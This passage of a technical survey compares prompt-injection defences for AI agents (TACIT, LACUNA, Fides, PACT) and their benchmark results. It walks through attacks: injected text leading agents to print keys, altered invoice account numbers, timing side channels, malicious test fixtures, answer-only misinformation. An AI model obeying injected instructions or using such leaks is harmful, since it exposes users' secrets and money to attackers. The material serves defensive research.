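The compiler checks the whole program before any of it runs, so an error in the last line prevents the first line from running. *LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which describes a later system from the same university, EPFL in Lausanne, shows this with a program that subtracts 50 from a balance of 100 and then returns a value of the wrong type. The compiler rejects the program, and the balance stays at 100. A harness that checks tool calls one by one could refuse the last call only after carrying out the earlier ones.

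### Files as program values

In TACIT, a file is an object in the program, with operations such as `read` and `append`. Code can use the file only if it has a reference to the object, so the reference is an object capability. To share the file with a function, a program passes the reference as an ordinary argument:

```
def addTotal(report: FileEntry^) =
    report.append("Total: 900")
```

`addTotal` can use the file it receives but has no reference to any other. In ordinary Scala, it could still open other files by name through the Java library. TACIT therefore compiles the agent's code in safe mode, a restricted form of Scala that excludes the functions for doing so. Safe mode also forbids unchecked type conversions, which could make the compiler lose track of a capability, and reflection, which lets a running program find and call code by name. The agent's code can then reach files, other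 programs and the network only through TACIT's library.

Earlier object-capability languages, such as E and Joe-E, enforce these rules only while a program runs. A caller can't tell from a function's type whether the function has kept a reference to a network connection. Scala's capture checking adds this information to the type.

### Capture sets

A capture set lists the capabilities that a value may use or retain. Here is a slightly extended version of an example from Pham, Bračevac and colleagues (2026), in *Classifying Capabilities (Extended Version)*:

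```
def main(fs: Filesystem^, net: Network^) =
    def run(task: () ->{net} Unit) = task()

    run(() => net.send("hello"))            // accepted
    run(() => net.send(fs.read("secret")))  // error: fs not in {net}
```

The mark `^` makes the compiler track `fs` and `net` as capabilities. The type `() ->{net} Unit` describes a function that takes no arguments, returns no useful value and may use `net` but no other capability. The compiler infers that the function in the last line uses both `net` and `fs`. Since `run` accepts only functions whose capture set is contained in `{net}`, the compiler rejects the program.

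A capture set is an upper limit on the capabilities a function can use. If a function mentions `fs` in a branch that never runs, the compiler still includes `fs` in the set, so it can reject a harmless program.

A function with an empty capture set is pure, and programmers write its type with a plain arrow, as in `String -> Int`. It can compute a result from its input but can't write to a file, contact a server or print anything. Odersky and colleagues use "local purity" to mean being able to require this of one part of a program while the rest has side effects. The function is confined much like Max's calculator, except that the compiler establishes the confinement by inspecting the function's code.

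### A file capability that escapes its block

A TACIT program gets access to files by calling `requestFileSystem` with a folder and a block of code. The capability is valid only inside the block. An agent might try to keep it longer by returning a function that uses it:

```
val bad = requestFileSystem("/data"): fs =>
    () => fs.access("secret.txt").read()
bad()
```

The inner function would read the file only in the last line, after the block has ended. Its capture set contains `fs`, but `fs` doesn't exist outside the block, so the type of `bad` can't include `fs` and the compiler rejects the program. In one of the researchers' tests, an agent tried to return a list of file objects from such a block, and the compiler rejected that code for the same reason.

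If the program reads the file inside the block and returns the text, the compiler accepts it, because text carries no capability. Alice could disconnect her forwarder for debug.txt whenever she chose, but in TACIT the structure of the program determines when access ends, and no usable copy of the capability remains afterward.

### Comparing classified contracts

Ending access to a file does not protect text the agent has already read. Odersky and colleagues consider a user who asks an agent to compare confidential contracts and summarise the changes. The agent runs on a cloud company's model, which must not see the contracts, and nothing written in them should redirect the agent.

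TACIT puts the text of each contract in a wrapper called `Classified`. The agent's program can pass the wrapper around but can't take the text out, because that requires a capability the agent doesn't have. It can work on the text only through an operation called `map`:

```
class Classified[T]:
    def map[U](f: T -> U): Classified[U]
```

The letters `T` and `U` stand for any types. `map` applies the function `f` to the hidden content and wraps the result again. The plain arrow requires `f` to be pure. In simplified form, the agent's program for the contracts could be:

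```
val before  = readClassified("contracts/2025.txt")
val after   = readClassified("contracts/2026.txt")
val changes = before.aggregate(after).map((a, b) => diff(a, b))
val summary = changes.map(text => summarize(text))
writeClassified("contracts/summary.txt", summary)
println(summary)
```

`aggregate` combines two wrapped values into a wrapped pair, and `diff` finds the differences between the texts. `summarize` sends those differences to a separate model that the user trusts with the contracts, perhaps one on the user's own computer. This model has no tools and keeps no record of earlier requests. If a contract contains an instruction to email it to a competitor, the trusted model may read the instruction but cannot send email, although the instruction could still distort the summary.

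Suppose injected text elsewhere in the project persuades the cloud model to reveal a classified value. One agent in the tests wrote this program for an access key:

```
githubKey.map { key =>
    println(s"GitHub API Key: $key")
}
```

Printing requires a capability, so the function isn't pure and the compiler rejects it. The compiler also rejected a program that tried to write classified text to a file inside `map`. The rule doesn't depend on recognising the secret in the output, so it also blocks a program that encodes or paraphrases the key before printing it.

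The last line of the contracts program prints the summary outside `map`, which is allowed because `println` receives the wrapper. TACIT has two output channels. The normal channel returns only `Classified(****)` to the cloud model, while a secure channel shows the summary on the user's terminal. If the user asks how long the summary is, the agent can compute `summary.map(_.length)` without seeing the text, and TACIT again shows the number only to the user. Because TACIT keeps the text out of the model's context, it doesn't need to track secrets there, as systems that label data at run time must.

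Errors could also reveal a secret. An agent might write a function that fails only if a key starts with the letter A, then watch for the failure. TACIT catches such errors and hides their messages. This protects the key, but it also means the agent may not find out why a legitimate program failed.

The agent also has to choose its function before the wrapper's contents are read, so it can't adapt its plan to an unexpected clause in a contract. LACUNA relaxes this restriction by letting the function passed to `map` call a trusted local model to write more code after seeing the content. The compiler requires that code to be pure too.

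### What has to be trusted

TACIT's guarantee doesn't depend on the cloud model, which Odersky and colleagues treat as a possible attacker. It depends on several other parts of the system:

| Trusted part | What a fault could allow |
|---|---|
| Scala compiler | Accepting a function as pure although it can write to a file |
| TACIT's library | Giving the agent access without a capability |
| Program that runs the compiled code | Ignoring restrictions that the compiler had checked |
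| Trusted model and its service | Keeping or disclosing the contracts |
| List of classified files | Showing a confidential file to the cloud model as ordinary text |
| Agent's settings | Leaving other tools available that bypass TACIT |

The last risk is easy to overlook because TACIT works with existing products such as Claude Code, which have their own tools for files and shell commands. The laboratory's documentation on GitHub (lampepfl, *TACIT*) recommends that users disable these tools.

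The compiler's part of the guarantee is also still developing. Pham and colleagues used Lean 4, a proof checker, to verify that a small formal version of Scala enforces its capture rules. Odersky and colleagues acknowledge that safe mode still needs its own proof. VirtusLab's *Safe Scala* describes safe mode as available only in the compiler's nightly builds. According to lampepfl, TACIT initially enforced safe mode by searching the agent's code for forbidden patterns. Such a search misses any unsafe code that its patterns don't cover. Glama's *TACIT*, a later copy of the documentation on a directory of MCP servers, lists the compiler's own enforcement as an additional check that is on by default.

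Even a sound compiler relies on correct declarations in its libraries. Scala's standard `Try` type runs some code and stores either the result or the error. Its declared type treated the stored value as pure, although reading it can raise the error again, which uses a capability. Pham and colleagues gave `Try` a more precise type. This mistake concerned errors, not file access, but a similar one in TACIT's library could make the compiler accept a function that sends data out.

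### Who chooses the folder

Inside a program, TACIT uses object capabilities. But the agent gets its first capability by naming a folder, as in `requestFileSystem("/data")`, which creates a capability from a string the model wrote. If TACIT granted every such request, the agent would have ambient authority over the whole disk, and injected text could extend the agent's access by getting the model to write a different string.

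Administrators therefore need to limit what the agent can request. The settings listed by lampepfl can mark files as classified and block some commands, but they don't limit which folders or network hosts a program may request. The later version described by Glama adds these limits. By default, the agent can request only folders inside the one where the server started, but any host unless the administrator provides a list.

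This matters for data that nobody has classified. In the GitHub attack, injected text made an agent copy private information to a public page. Under TACIT, the compiler accepts a program that reads an ordinary file and sends its text to a permitted host. If there is no list of permitted hosts, the attacker can choose the host.

The later version also lets programs send classified data to a permitted host, so an agent can, for example, log in to a service with a key it can't read. But according to Glama's description, if the administrator hasn't limited the hosts, injected code could request access to the attacker's server and send the key there.

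The contracts example in the paper avoids this problem. Whoever sets up the task creates one object for the document database and another for the output file. The agent's program can use these objects without requesting any folder, much as Hardy's compiler would have received a capability for its output file.

### The safety test

Odersky and colleagues tested TACIT on a small Scala project with a folder of secrets, including access keys and internal documents. They gave the agent 12 legitimate tasks, such as listing the functions described in a README or summarising a classified incident report. They combined each task with 10 injections, for 120 trials. Some injections imitated system messages or claimed the secrets were only test data, and others supplied Scala code for reading the secrets.

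In another 11 trials, the malicious request came from the user rather than from an injection. In five, the user asked for secrets directly, and in six, the user gave a pretext, such as an administrator replacing keys in an emergency.

The researchers ran all 131 trials with each of two models, once with the secrets in `Classified` wrappers and once as plain text. They counted a trial as secure if no secret appeared in the agent's output:

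| Model and trials | Secure with wrappers | Secure without wrappers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, 120 injections | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, 11 malicious requests | 100% | 81.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, all 131 | 100% | 98.5% |
| MiniMax M2.5, 120 injections | 100% | 97.5% |
| MiniMax M2.5, 11 malicious requests | 100% | 27.3% |
| MiniMax M2.5, all 131 | 100% | 91.6% |

Most of the measured improvement came from the malicious requests. Without wrappers, the two models leaked secrets in 13 trials, and ten of those trials involved malicious requests. In the injection trials without wrappers, Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaked nothing and MiniMax M2.5 leaked in three of its 120 trials. MiniMax M2.5 had no leaks with wrappers, but the difference is small enough to be due to chance.

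The researchers credit the perfect results to the type system, which they say blocked every attack. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 also resisted every injection without the type system, so the compiler may have had little to block in those trials. The main reason to expect TACIT to stop injections is its rule that `map` accepts only pure functions. A harder test would search for programs that compile but still leak, since an attacker who knew about TACIT would look for them.

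The test of malicious requests measured only what appeared in the agent's output, but the secure channel can show classified values to the person at the terminal. TACIT therefore protects secrets from the cloud model and outsiders, but assumes that this person may see them.

The wrappers did not reduce how many legitimate tasks the models completed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 99.2% of the 120 injected tasks with wrappers and 83.3% without them, while MiniMax M2.5 completed 90.0% with them and 88.3% without. The researchers suggest that Claude's lower result without wrappers may reflect the test's limits on time and turns, which Claude often exceeded. Claude also sometimes stopped to warn the user about an injection instead of finishing the task.

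### Can models write these programs?

An agent that can't write working Scala would be safe but useless. Odersky and colleagues therefore compared TACIT with ordinary tool calls on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations. They ran each task ten times and reported the average share of tasks completed:

| Model | Airline, tool calls | Airline, TACIT | Retail, tool calls | Retail, TACIT |
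|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 43.8% | 45.2% | 53.3% | 57.0% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 58.4% | 61.0% | 75.1% | 77.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 57.8% | 58.6% | 74.6% | 75.5% |

TACIT did slightly better in every comparison except one. The researchers attribute the gains to the typed results, which are easier to work with than raw text, and to the compiler's error messages. The exception was on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software problems, where MiniMax M2.5 solved 41.7% with TACIT and 43.3% with ordinary tools, a difference of five problems.

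The compiler rejected between 0.32% and 7.93% of the customer-service programs, depending on the model and the domain, and the model usually corrected them in one or two attempts. Common mistakes included failing to handle a value that might be missing and writing a dollar sign where Scala expects a variable name. Compilation took less than a second.

LACUNA's results were less favourable. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it completed 76.0% of 392 τ²-bench tasks, compared with 90.0% for ordinary tool calls. Zhao and colleagues call this "on par" despite the gap of 14 percentage points. On the retail tasks, the compiler rejected 22.4% of the model's programs. LACUNA is more demanding for a model than TACIT because each piece of code must fit into a running program around it, and the tests of the two systems used different models. How much typed code hurts performance therefore seems to depend heavily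 on the design and the model.

### AgentDojo

The researchers' own safety test measured leaks of secrets, whereas AgentDojo includes attacks that try to make an agent send money or change a booking. In the paper's appendix, they adapted AgentDojo's four domains to TACIT and compared the results with published figures for the CaMeL defence. Each model faced 963 attacks. With TACIT, no attacks succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro and one succeeded against o4-mini-high, the same totals as with CaMeL.

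Only one attack on TACIT counted as a success, and it did not change the agent's booking. A user asked the agent to book hotel A, whose reviews contained a planted recommendation for hotel B. The agent booked hotel A but quoted the reviews, and AgentDojo counted the mention of hotel B as a success for the attacker.

The share of user tasks completed varied much more:

| Domain | Gemini 2.5 Pro, CaMeL | Gemini 2.5 Pro, TACIT | o4-mini-high, CaMeL | o4-mini-high, TACIT |
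|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 52.8% | 56.9% | 62.5% | 59.0% |
| Workspace | 53.8% | 50.5% | 81.4% | 52.9% |
| Slack | 48.6% | 40.0% | 68.6% | 47.6% |
| Travel | 1.4% | 64.3% | 74.3% | 68.6% |

Odersky and colleagues describe the two systems' utility as comparable, which is fair for banking, but with o4-mini-high TACIT completed far fewer workspace and Slack tasks. The comparison also includes no unprotected agent, so it doesn't show how much either system reduces utility.

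TACIT stopped these attacks partly by keeping injected text away from the main model. The agent received emails, chat messages and bank records in wrappers, and its programs passed their contents to an auxiliary model, which extracted whatever the task needed. But an injection can still influence the auxiliary model. For instance, text in a bill the agent has to pay could make the auxiliary model return the attacker's account number.

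A strictly pure function couldn't make such a payment, but the agent's instructions for this test advise it to keep its functions pure "when possible" and to place lasting actions where it wants them to happen. This suggests that the test's interfaces allowed some actions inside `map`. If so, the AgentDojo experiment did not test the strict rule that protects the contracts.

According to Glama's copy of the documentation, the wrapper protects "confidentiality, not integrity". A program can wrap any text and, by default, write it to a classified file. An injection could therefore replace the list of keys accepted for logging in to a computer, even though the agent can't read the old list. The attack on the signing key in `src/auth/keys.py` would also work if the agent had permission to write there. An administrator can prevent writes to classified files, but then the agent can't save its contract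 summary in one.

### Timing and external commands

A pure function can't print a secret, but it can take longer for some secrets than for others. An agent could write a function that loops for ten seconds if a key starts with A and finishes immediately otherwise. The cloud model would receive only `Classified(****)`, but the delay would reveal whether the key starts with A. The agent could recover more of the key by repeating this with other guesses. Odersky and colleagues exclude such channels from their guarantee, as Miller and Shapiro did for confinement.

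External commands create a larger gap for coding agents. The compiler can check which code has permission to start `pytest`, but not what `pytest` does afterwards. The tests run outside Scala with whatever access the operating system gives them, so a malicious fixture could read a secret file directly and send it to a server. For this reason, Zhao and colleagues describe starting a process as ambient authority.

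TACIT uses a list to limit which commands can run, and its designers recommend permitting only specific safe ones. But work on a software project usually requires running its tests. Odersky et al. and VirtusLab both recommend also using an operating-system sandbox, which could keep the test process from accessing secret files and the network.

### Writing the interfaces

Someone has to write an interface that describes each tool to the compiler. The reusable part of TACIT, which includes the wrapper and the capabilities for files, commands and the network, is about 1,000 lines of Scala. The airline and retail interfaces are a few hundred lines each, about as long as the tool descriptions they replaced. Odersky and colleagues expect agents to help write such interfaces from existing descriptions and people to review them before use.

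Reviewers have to catch mistakes that the compiler can't. For example, a developer who adds a database must declare its permission as a tracked capability, or a program could keep the permission after its block ends. The developer must also block direct use of the underlying database library. TACIT's later version makes the constructors for permission objects private so that agent code can't create one and give itself access.

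The interface also determines how much authority each capability gives a program. In the documentation's database example, one permission lets a program run any query on a connection. The published airline interface includes `cancelReservation(reservationId: String)`, so the compiler checks that the reservation number is a string but not that the reservation belongs to the customer in the conversation. A developer could instead give the program an object for each of that customer's reservations, each with its own `cancel` operation. The program would then be unable to cancel anyone else's.

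## Fides and PACT: when an attacker misuses a permission the agent needs

Suppose a company's assistant reads invoices and pays them. It needs permission to read the invoice folder and to send money. A new supplier, Brandt, sends an invoice for 900, payable to account B-40. An attacker who can alter the file replaces B-40 with X-99. The assistant then calls `send_money(to="X-99", amount=900)`, using a capability for the kind of operation the user asked for.

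In the GitHub case, a harness could withhold access to private repositories because the task didn't need them, but here it can't withhold the permission to pay. It could limit the permission to suppliers the company has paid before, which would stop the payment to X-99. But that would also stop the first payment to every new supplier, including Brandt, and any payment to an existing supplier that has changed banks. If the assistant approves new suppliers based on their invoices, the attacker can get approved too.

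A sandbox would not help either, because it would have to permit payments. *Authority Is Not a String* also suggests information-flow control to address misuse of authority that an agent was meant to have. Information-flow control restricts which data may influence an action and who may receive the data.

### A definition of freedom from confused deputy attacks

To prove in 2016 that capabilities cannot prevent every confused deputy attack, Rajani and colleagues first had to define when a program is free from such attacks. Their programs run in stages, each with the authority of one party. One stage is a gap that the attacker can fill with any code. There is also a list of memory locations that the attacker wants to change. The program is free from confused deputy attacks if at least one of these conditions holds for every location on the list:

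1. The location ends up with the same value whatever code the attacker puts in the gap.
2. The attacker could have written the final value there using only their own authority.

If the first condition holds, the attacker has no influence over the location. If the second holds, the attacker doesn't need a deputy.

Capabilities prevent the attack on the Tymshare compiler because the attacker can't supply a reference to the billing file. But Rajani and colleagues give a counterexample in which the attacker passes no reference at all. Adapted to the invoice, it looks like this:

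```
attacker:  invoice := "X-99"
deputy:    payment := read(invoice)
```

The attacker may write to `invoice` but not to `payment`. The deputy may write to `payment` and intends to. If the attacker had written "Y-12" instead, `payment` would contain "Y-12", so the first condition fails. The second condition fails because the attacker could not have written either value to `payment` directly. The capability rules allow the program to run because each party uses only references it is entitled to.

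An attacker can also influence the value without supplying it. In another counterexample, the deputy writes one of two fixed numbers, depending on a true-or-false input that the attacker controls. Similarly, an invoice could influence whether the assistant marks a bill as paid or disputed.

### When capabilities are enough

Capabilities do guarantee freedom from these attacks under two restrictions. Neither the deputy's code nor the memory at the program's start may contain a capability to write to any location on the attacker's list that the attacker couldn't write to directly. The deputy then can't write to these locations, so the attacker can't misuse its authority to do so. Under the same restrictions, the invoice assistant would have no permission to pay. Rajani and colleagues concede that the restrictions make their language useless for almost all practical purposes.

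They instead track provenance. Each value has a label that records the lowest trust level among the sources used to compute it. Before writing a value to a location, the program compares the value's label with the trust level of the location's owner. In the invoice example, the value read from `invoice` has the attacker's trust level, so the program stops before it changes `payment`.

They describe two versions of this check. One tracks only values that the program reads and copies, while the other also tracks the decisions those values influence:

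| What the deputy does | Capabilities stop the attack | Tracking values stops it | Tracking values and decisions stops it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes to a file the attacker chose | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Copies the attacker's value to a protected location | No | Yes | Yes |
| Uses the attacker's true-or-false value to choose what to write | No | No | Yes |

Tracking both prevents every confused deputy attack in their language without restricting the program. But it is less efficient and stops some harmless programs, including one that makes the same kind of choice but gives an attacker no chance to run code.

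The definition is also too strict for some legitimate services. A user of the compiler influences the amount in the billing file by submitting a longer program, despite having no right to write to that file. Rajani and colleagues therefore let a programmer endorse a stage, which exempts it from the definition and from the provenance check. Invoices need a similar exemption, because a supplier is supposed to influence whom the company pays and how much. A programmer has to decide which influences are acceptable, because the proof doesn't determine this.

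### Labels in Fides

In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) apply similar tracking to AI agents. Fides, the system they developed at Microsoft, gives data two labels. The integrity label shows whether the data is trusted or untrusted. The confidentiality label either marks the data as public or secret or lists the people who may read it. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes integrity and confidentiality as the properties such labels most commonly represent.

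When Fides combines data, the result is untrusted if any part of it was untrusted, and only people who may read every part may read the result. For example:

| Data | Integrity | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| Brandt's invoice | Untrusted | User, accountant |
| The company's contract with Brandt | Trusted | User, lawyer |
| A comparison of the two | Untrusted | User |

Fides checks these labels before a tool call. One policy permits a call with significant consequences only if the decision to make it and all its argument values are trusted. Another policy, for confidentiality, permits a call that sends data only if every recipient may read that data, so the assistant couldn't email the comparison to the accountant. The confidentiality policy alone doesn't prevent prompt injection, but it limits what an injection can leak.

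It's hard to determine which parts of the context influenced a model's output, so Fides gives the output the combined label of everything in the context. If an ordinary agent reads one untrusted invoice, all its later decisions are labelled untrusted. The first policy would then block even a rent payment to an account number the user had typed.

Fides reduces this problem by storing untrusted tool results in variables and showing the main model only their names. The main model can pass a variable to a tool, or ask a separate model without tools to extract information from it. The answer goes into another variable and keeps the untrusted label. If the main model needs to see the contents, it can open the variable, but the main model's context then becomes untrusted. TACIT, by Odersky and colleagues, uses a similar wrapper called `Classified` to keep secrets out of the model's context.

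CaMeL achieves a similar separation by using an interpreter with two models, according to *Authority Is Not a String*.

### Paying the invoice with Fides

If the user asks the assistant to pay the invoice in `brandt.txt`, Fides can handle the task as follows:

```
read_file("brandt.txt")                  -> #invoice  (untrusted)
query_llm("Which account?", #invoice)    -> #account  (untrusted)
query_llm("What amount?", #invoice)      -> #amount   (untrusted)
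send_money(to=#account, amount=#amount)
```

The main model sees the user's request and the variable names but none of the invoice's text, so its decision to call `send_money` is trusted. If the invoice contained an instruction to change the user's password, the separate model might read it but would have no tool to carry it out.

The payment's arguments are still untrusted. A policy that requires trusted arguments would block the payment to X-99, but it would also block a payment to B-40 on an honest invoice. In their experiments, Costa and colleagues used a looser policy for `send_money`, which checks only whether the decision to call the tool is trusted and would therefore let Fides pay the attacker.

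Fides can also restrict the separate model's answers. A yes-or-no answer can carry only one bit, so a policy may accept it even though it came from an untrusted invoice. The separate model could also choose a payee from a fixed list of suppliers. The invoice could then make the model choose the wrong supplier but could not add X-99 to the list. The assistant still couldn't pay a new supplier this way. Costa and colleagues did not test restricted answers because most of the benchmark's tasks didn't need them.

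### Fides on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues tested Fides on AgentDojo's user tasks, pairing each with every injection task in the same domain. They counted an attack as successful if AgentDojo judged that the agent had achieved the attacker's goal, then checked the successes by hand. With GPT-4o, the results were:

| Agent | Successful attacks according to AgentDojo | After the manual check |
|---|---|---|
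| Unprotected | 160 | 152 |
| Fides without policy checks | 23 | 21 |
| Fides with policy checks | 3 | 0 |

The manual check removed cases where Fides blocked the harmful call but AgentDojo still counted the attack as successful. It also removed actions that the policies permit and attacks that changed only the text of an answer. The zero therefore means no attack violated the policies the researchers chose.

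The injections contained instructions for the agent to make particular tool calls. Hiding these instructions from the main model is an effective defence, but the test provides little evidence of whether it also works against an invoice that just gives the separate model a false account number.

The researchers also knew where the attacks would appear. They marked a data field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it. A company would have to label its data without that knowledge. If it missed a field that an attacker could change, Fides would treat the attacker's text as trusted.

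Fides completed considerably fewer tasks than the unprotected agent in tests without attacks:

| Domain | Unprotected, GPT-4o | Labels and policy checks without variables, GPT-4o | Fides with policy checks, GPT-4o | Fides with policy checks, o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% | 64.5% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% | 68.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% | 56.2% |
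| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% | 54.3% |

The third column shows the effect of letting labels spread through the agent's context. In Slack, the agent could complete only a fifth of its tasks. Using variables recovered part of the loss everywhere except in travel, where the policies permitted many tools even in an untrusted context and GPT-4o often struggled to use the variables. The reasoning model o1 used them better.

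Banking remained difficult even for o1. In 43.8% of banking tasks, the correct sequence of calls depends on data the agent has to read. For example, a user may ask the agent to follow the instructions in a file. Fides blocks this by design if the instructions require a payment. These figures also come from the looser payment policy, and a policy that checked the payee's label would probably prevent the agent from completing even more banking tasks.

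### PACT's check on each argument

In Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security*, the main example is a user who asks an agent to summarise a web page and email the summary to their boss. The page should influence the body of the email but not its recipient. Their system, PACT, therefore sets a separate requirement for each argument of a tool call, based on the argument's role:

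| Role | Examples | Minimum trust by default |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Recipient, account, file path | User |
| Command | Shell command, query that changes data | User or trusted constant, depending on the tool |
| Credential | Password, access key | Trusted constant |
| Content | Message body, summary | External text may be acceptable |
| Selector | Search filter, object identifier | Depends on the tool |
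| Control | Setting that allows overwriting | Conservative default |

PACT ranks sources by trust. Constants supplied by the framework rank highest, followed by the user and structured output from internal tools, with external text lowest. When PACT combines values, the result gets the lowest trust level among them and keeps a record of all their sources. A tool's summary of a web page is therefore still marked as coming from that page. Before a tool call, PACT checks each argument's trust level and whether any of its sources are forbidden for that argument.

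Fan and colleagues prove that a system with only one label per tool must make mistakes on tasks like the email. Blocking every call influenced by external text also blocks the legitimate summary, while allowing such calls lets a malicious page set the recipient. They classify Fides as this kind of system, but Costa and colleagues describe a Fides policy that requires a trusted recipient while allowing an untrusted message. PACT mainly adds a systematic way to choose such requirements for many tools.

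### Paying the invoice with PACT

PACT's default rules treat an account as a target and a retrieved file as external. PACT therefore refuses to pay X-99 if the number came only from the invoice. It refuses B-40 for the same reason, much like the recipient check Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao designed for AgentCap. If the user types B-40 in the request, PACT accepts it. The published examples of roles don't include payment amounts, so a developer who classified the amount as content would leave it as unprotected as it is in AgentCap's example policy.

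When a value fails a check, PACT lets a trusted procedure issue a certificate that waives one requirement for specified argument roles. For example, the procedure could compare an account number with a verified supplier register, or ask the user to confirm it. The certificate does not erase the value's history. It is similar to the endorsement that Rajani and colleagues describe, but applies to a single value instead of a whole stage of the program.

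The possible rules have these effects on Brandt's invoice:

| Rule for the payment | Honest invoice, B-40 | Altered invoice, X-99 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability to pay any account | Pays Brandt | Pays the attacker |
| Capability to pay existing suppliers | Refuses | Refuses |
| Fides, checking only the decision to pay | Pays Brandt | Pays the attacker |
| Fides, also checking the arguments | Refuses | Refuses |
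| PACT, without a certificate | Refuses | Refuses |
| PACT, with a procedure for verifying accounts | Pays Brandt if verification succeeds | Refuses if the procedure detects the false account |

Only the last rule can distinguish the two invoices. Both account numbers come from the same external file, so they have the same provenance. The company needs information from another source to find out which one belongs to Brandt. If the procedure only shows the user an unfamiliar account number and an approval request, the user may approve X-99.

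### PACT's test results

Fan and colleagues first tested PACT on 17 scenarios in which they supplied the correct provenance. PACT allowed all nine harmless actions and blocked all eight attacks. Their own version of Fides allowed six of the harmless actions and blocked three of the attacks. The scenarios centred on the distinction that PACT makes between arguments, so this comparison mostly confirms that PACT's rule works as intended.

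On AgentDojo, PACT had to determine the roles and provenance automatically. The researchers reported the share of attacks that failed, which gives these attack success rates:

| Model | Attack success, without PACT → with PACT | Utility, without PACT → with PACT |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-turbo | 7.4% → 0% | 20.6% → 18.6% |
| Qwen-plus | 11.1% → 0% | 60.8% → 45.4% |
| Qwen-max | 3.7% → 0% | 46.4% → 38.1% |
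| Qwen2.5-72B | 3.7% → 0% | 46.4% → 42.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 11.1% → 0% | 59.8% → 46.4% |

PACT was tested on a version of the benchmark with 27 injection tasks, so the percentages without PACT correspond to between one and three successful attacks per model. Even if the tasks were independent, zero successes out of 27 would be compatible with an attack success rate of up to about 11%, at 95% confidence. The paper is also inconsistent about Qwen-turbo and Qwen-plus. Its results table shows that PACT stopped every attack on them, but the text gives 96.3%, which would mean that one attack succeeded on each.

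On InjecAgent, which has many more attacks, PACT blocked all 1,598 malicious calls. In a seven-day trial with 15 tools, it blocked 13 attacks and allowed all 267 harmless calls. Setting up the rules took 75 minutes. PACT's lower utility on AgentDojo suggests that it could obstruct ordinary work, but the trial was too small to show how often.

### When provenance is too broad or gets lost

Fides and PACT handle paraphrasing differently. Fides assumes that a model's output depends on everything in its context, so an attacker can't remove the untrusted label by getting the model to reword a passage. But the same assumption makes labels spread quickly.

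PACT tries to identify the source of each value. It first looks for an exact match in the user's request or an earlier tool result, then for recognisable transformations. If the source of a sensitive argument remains unclear, PACT treats the argument as untrusted. For other arguments, it uses a language model to classify the source. An account number is easy to match if the agent copies it exactly, but there may be nothing to match when the agent works out a file path from a description in an email.

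On 20 real MCP tools, PACT identified provenance correctly in 77.4% of cases and argument roles in 87.1%. Many errors only cause it to refuse legitimate calls, but treating external text as trusted can let an attack through. Consistent mistakes about roles are also dangerous. PACT blocked only 40% of attacks when the researchers deliberately classified every target as content. With its additional safety policies enabled, it still blocked 88% when they misclassified half of all arguments at random.

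Correct provenance doesn't show that the user intended a value for a particular purpose. If a user mentions both Brandt's account and the landlord's, PACT treats both numbers as coming from the user. An injection could then make the agent pay Brandt's bill to the landlord, or pay the rent twice. Fan and colleagues exclude attacks in which the model calls a dangerous tool with trusted values. Fides offers better protection here as long as the main model doesn't open the invoice, because the injected text then can't influence which calls the model makes.

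A decision based only on trusted data can still be a bad one. In one AgentDojo task, the user asked the agent to change their password if it found a suspicious transaction. Fides hid the transaction descriptions but showed the amounts and dates. GPT-4o treated a large transaction as suspicious and changed the password without opening the descriptions. The policy allowed the change because nothing untrusted had entered the context.

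Confidentiality labels have a similar gap. Suppose the assistant emails the accountant only if a confidential contract contains a penalty clause. Even if the email includes no text from the contract, the accountant could infer from receiving it that the clause exists. Costa and colleagues guarantee only that Fides controls the direct movement of data. This guarantee is much like that of the simpler form of provenance tracking that Rajani and colleagues describe. To prevent such inferences, Fides would have to block almost every publicly visible action after the agent read anything secret.

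### Attacks that change only the answer

An attacker may not need the agent to make a payment. If the user asks for a summary of this week's invoices, injected text could make the agent write that Brandt's new account is X-99. The user might then send the payment to X-99 themselves. Fides and PACT, like AgentCap, would have no payment call to check.

AgentDojo includes an attack of this type, in which the agent recommends a particular place to visit because it is "incredibly gorgeous". Costa and colleagues exclude such attacks from their count of successful injections. They point out that the text keeps its untrusted label, so an application could show a warning or withhold the text. They did not test whether people would pay attention to a warning. Withholding all untrusted text would prevent the attack, but it would also prevent the agent from showing the user a summary of an invoice.

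PACT accepts external text in content arguments by design, so it can't prevent that text from being false. Fan and colleagues also tested it on Agent-SafetyBench, which covers many kinds of unsafe behaviour besides prompt injection. PACT blocked 90.1% of the cases involving loss of property but only 48.1% of those involving misinformation.
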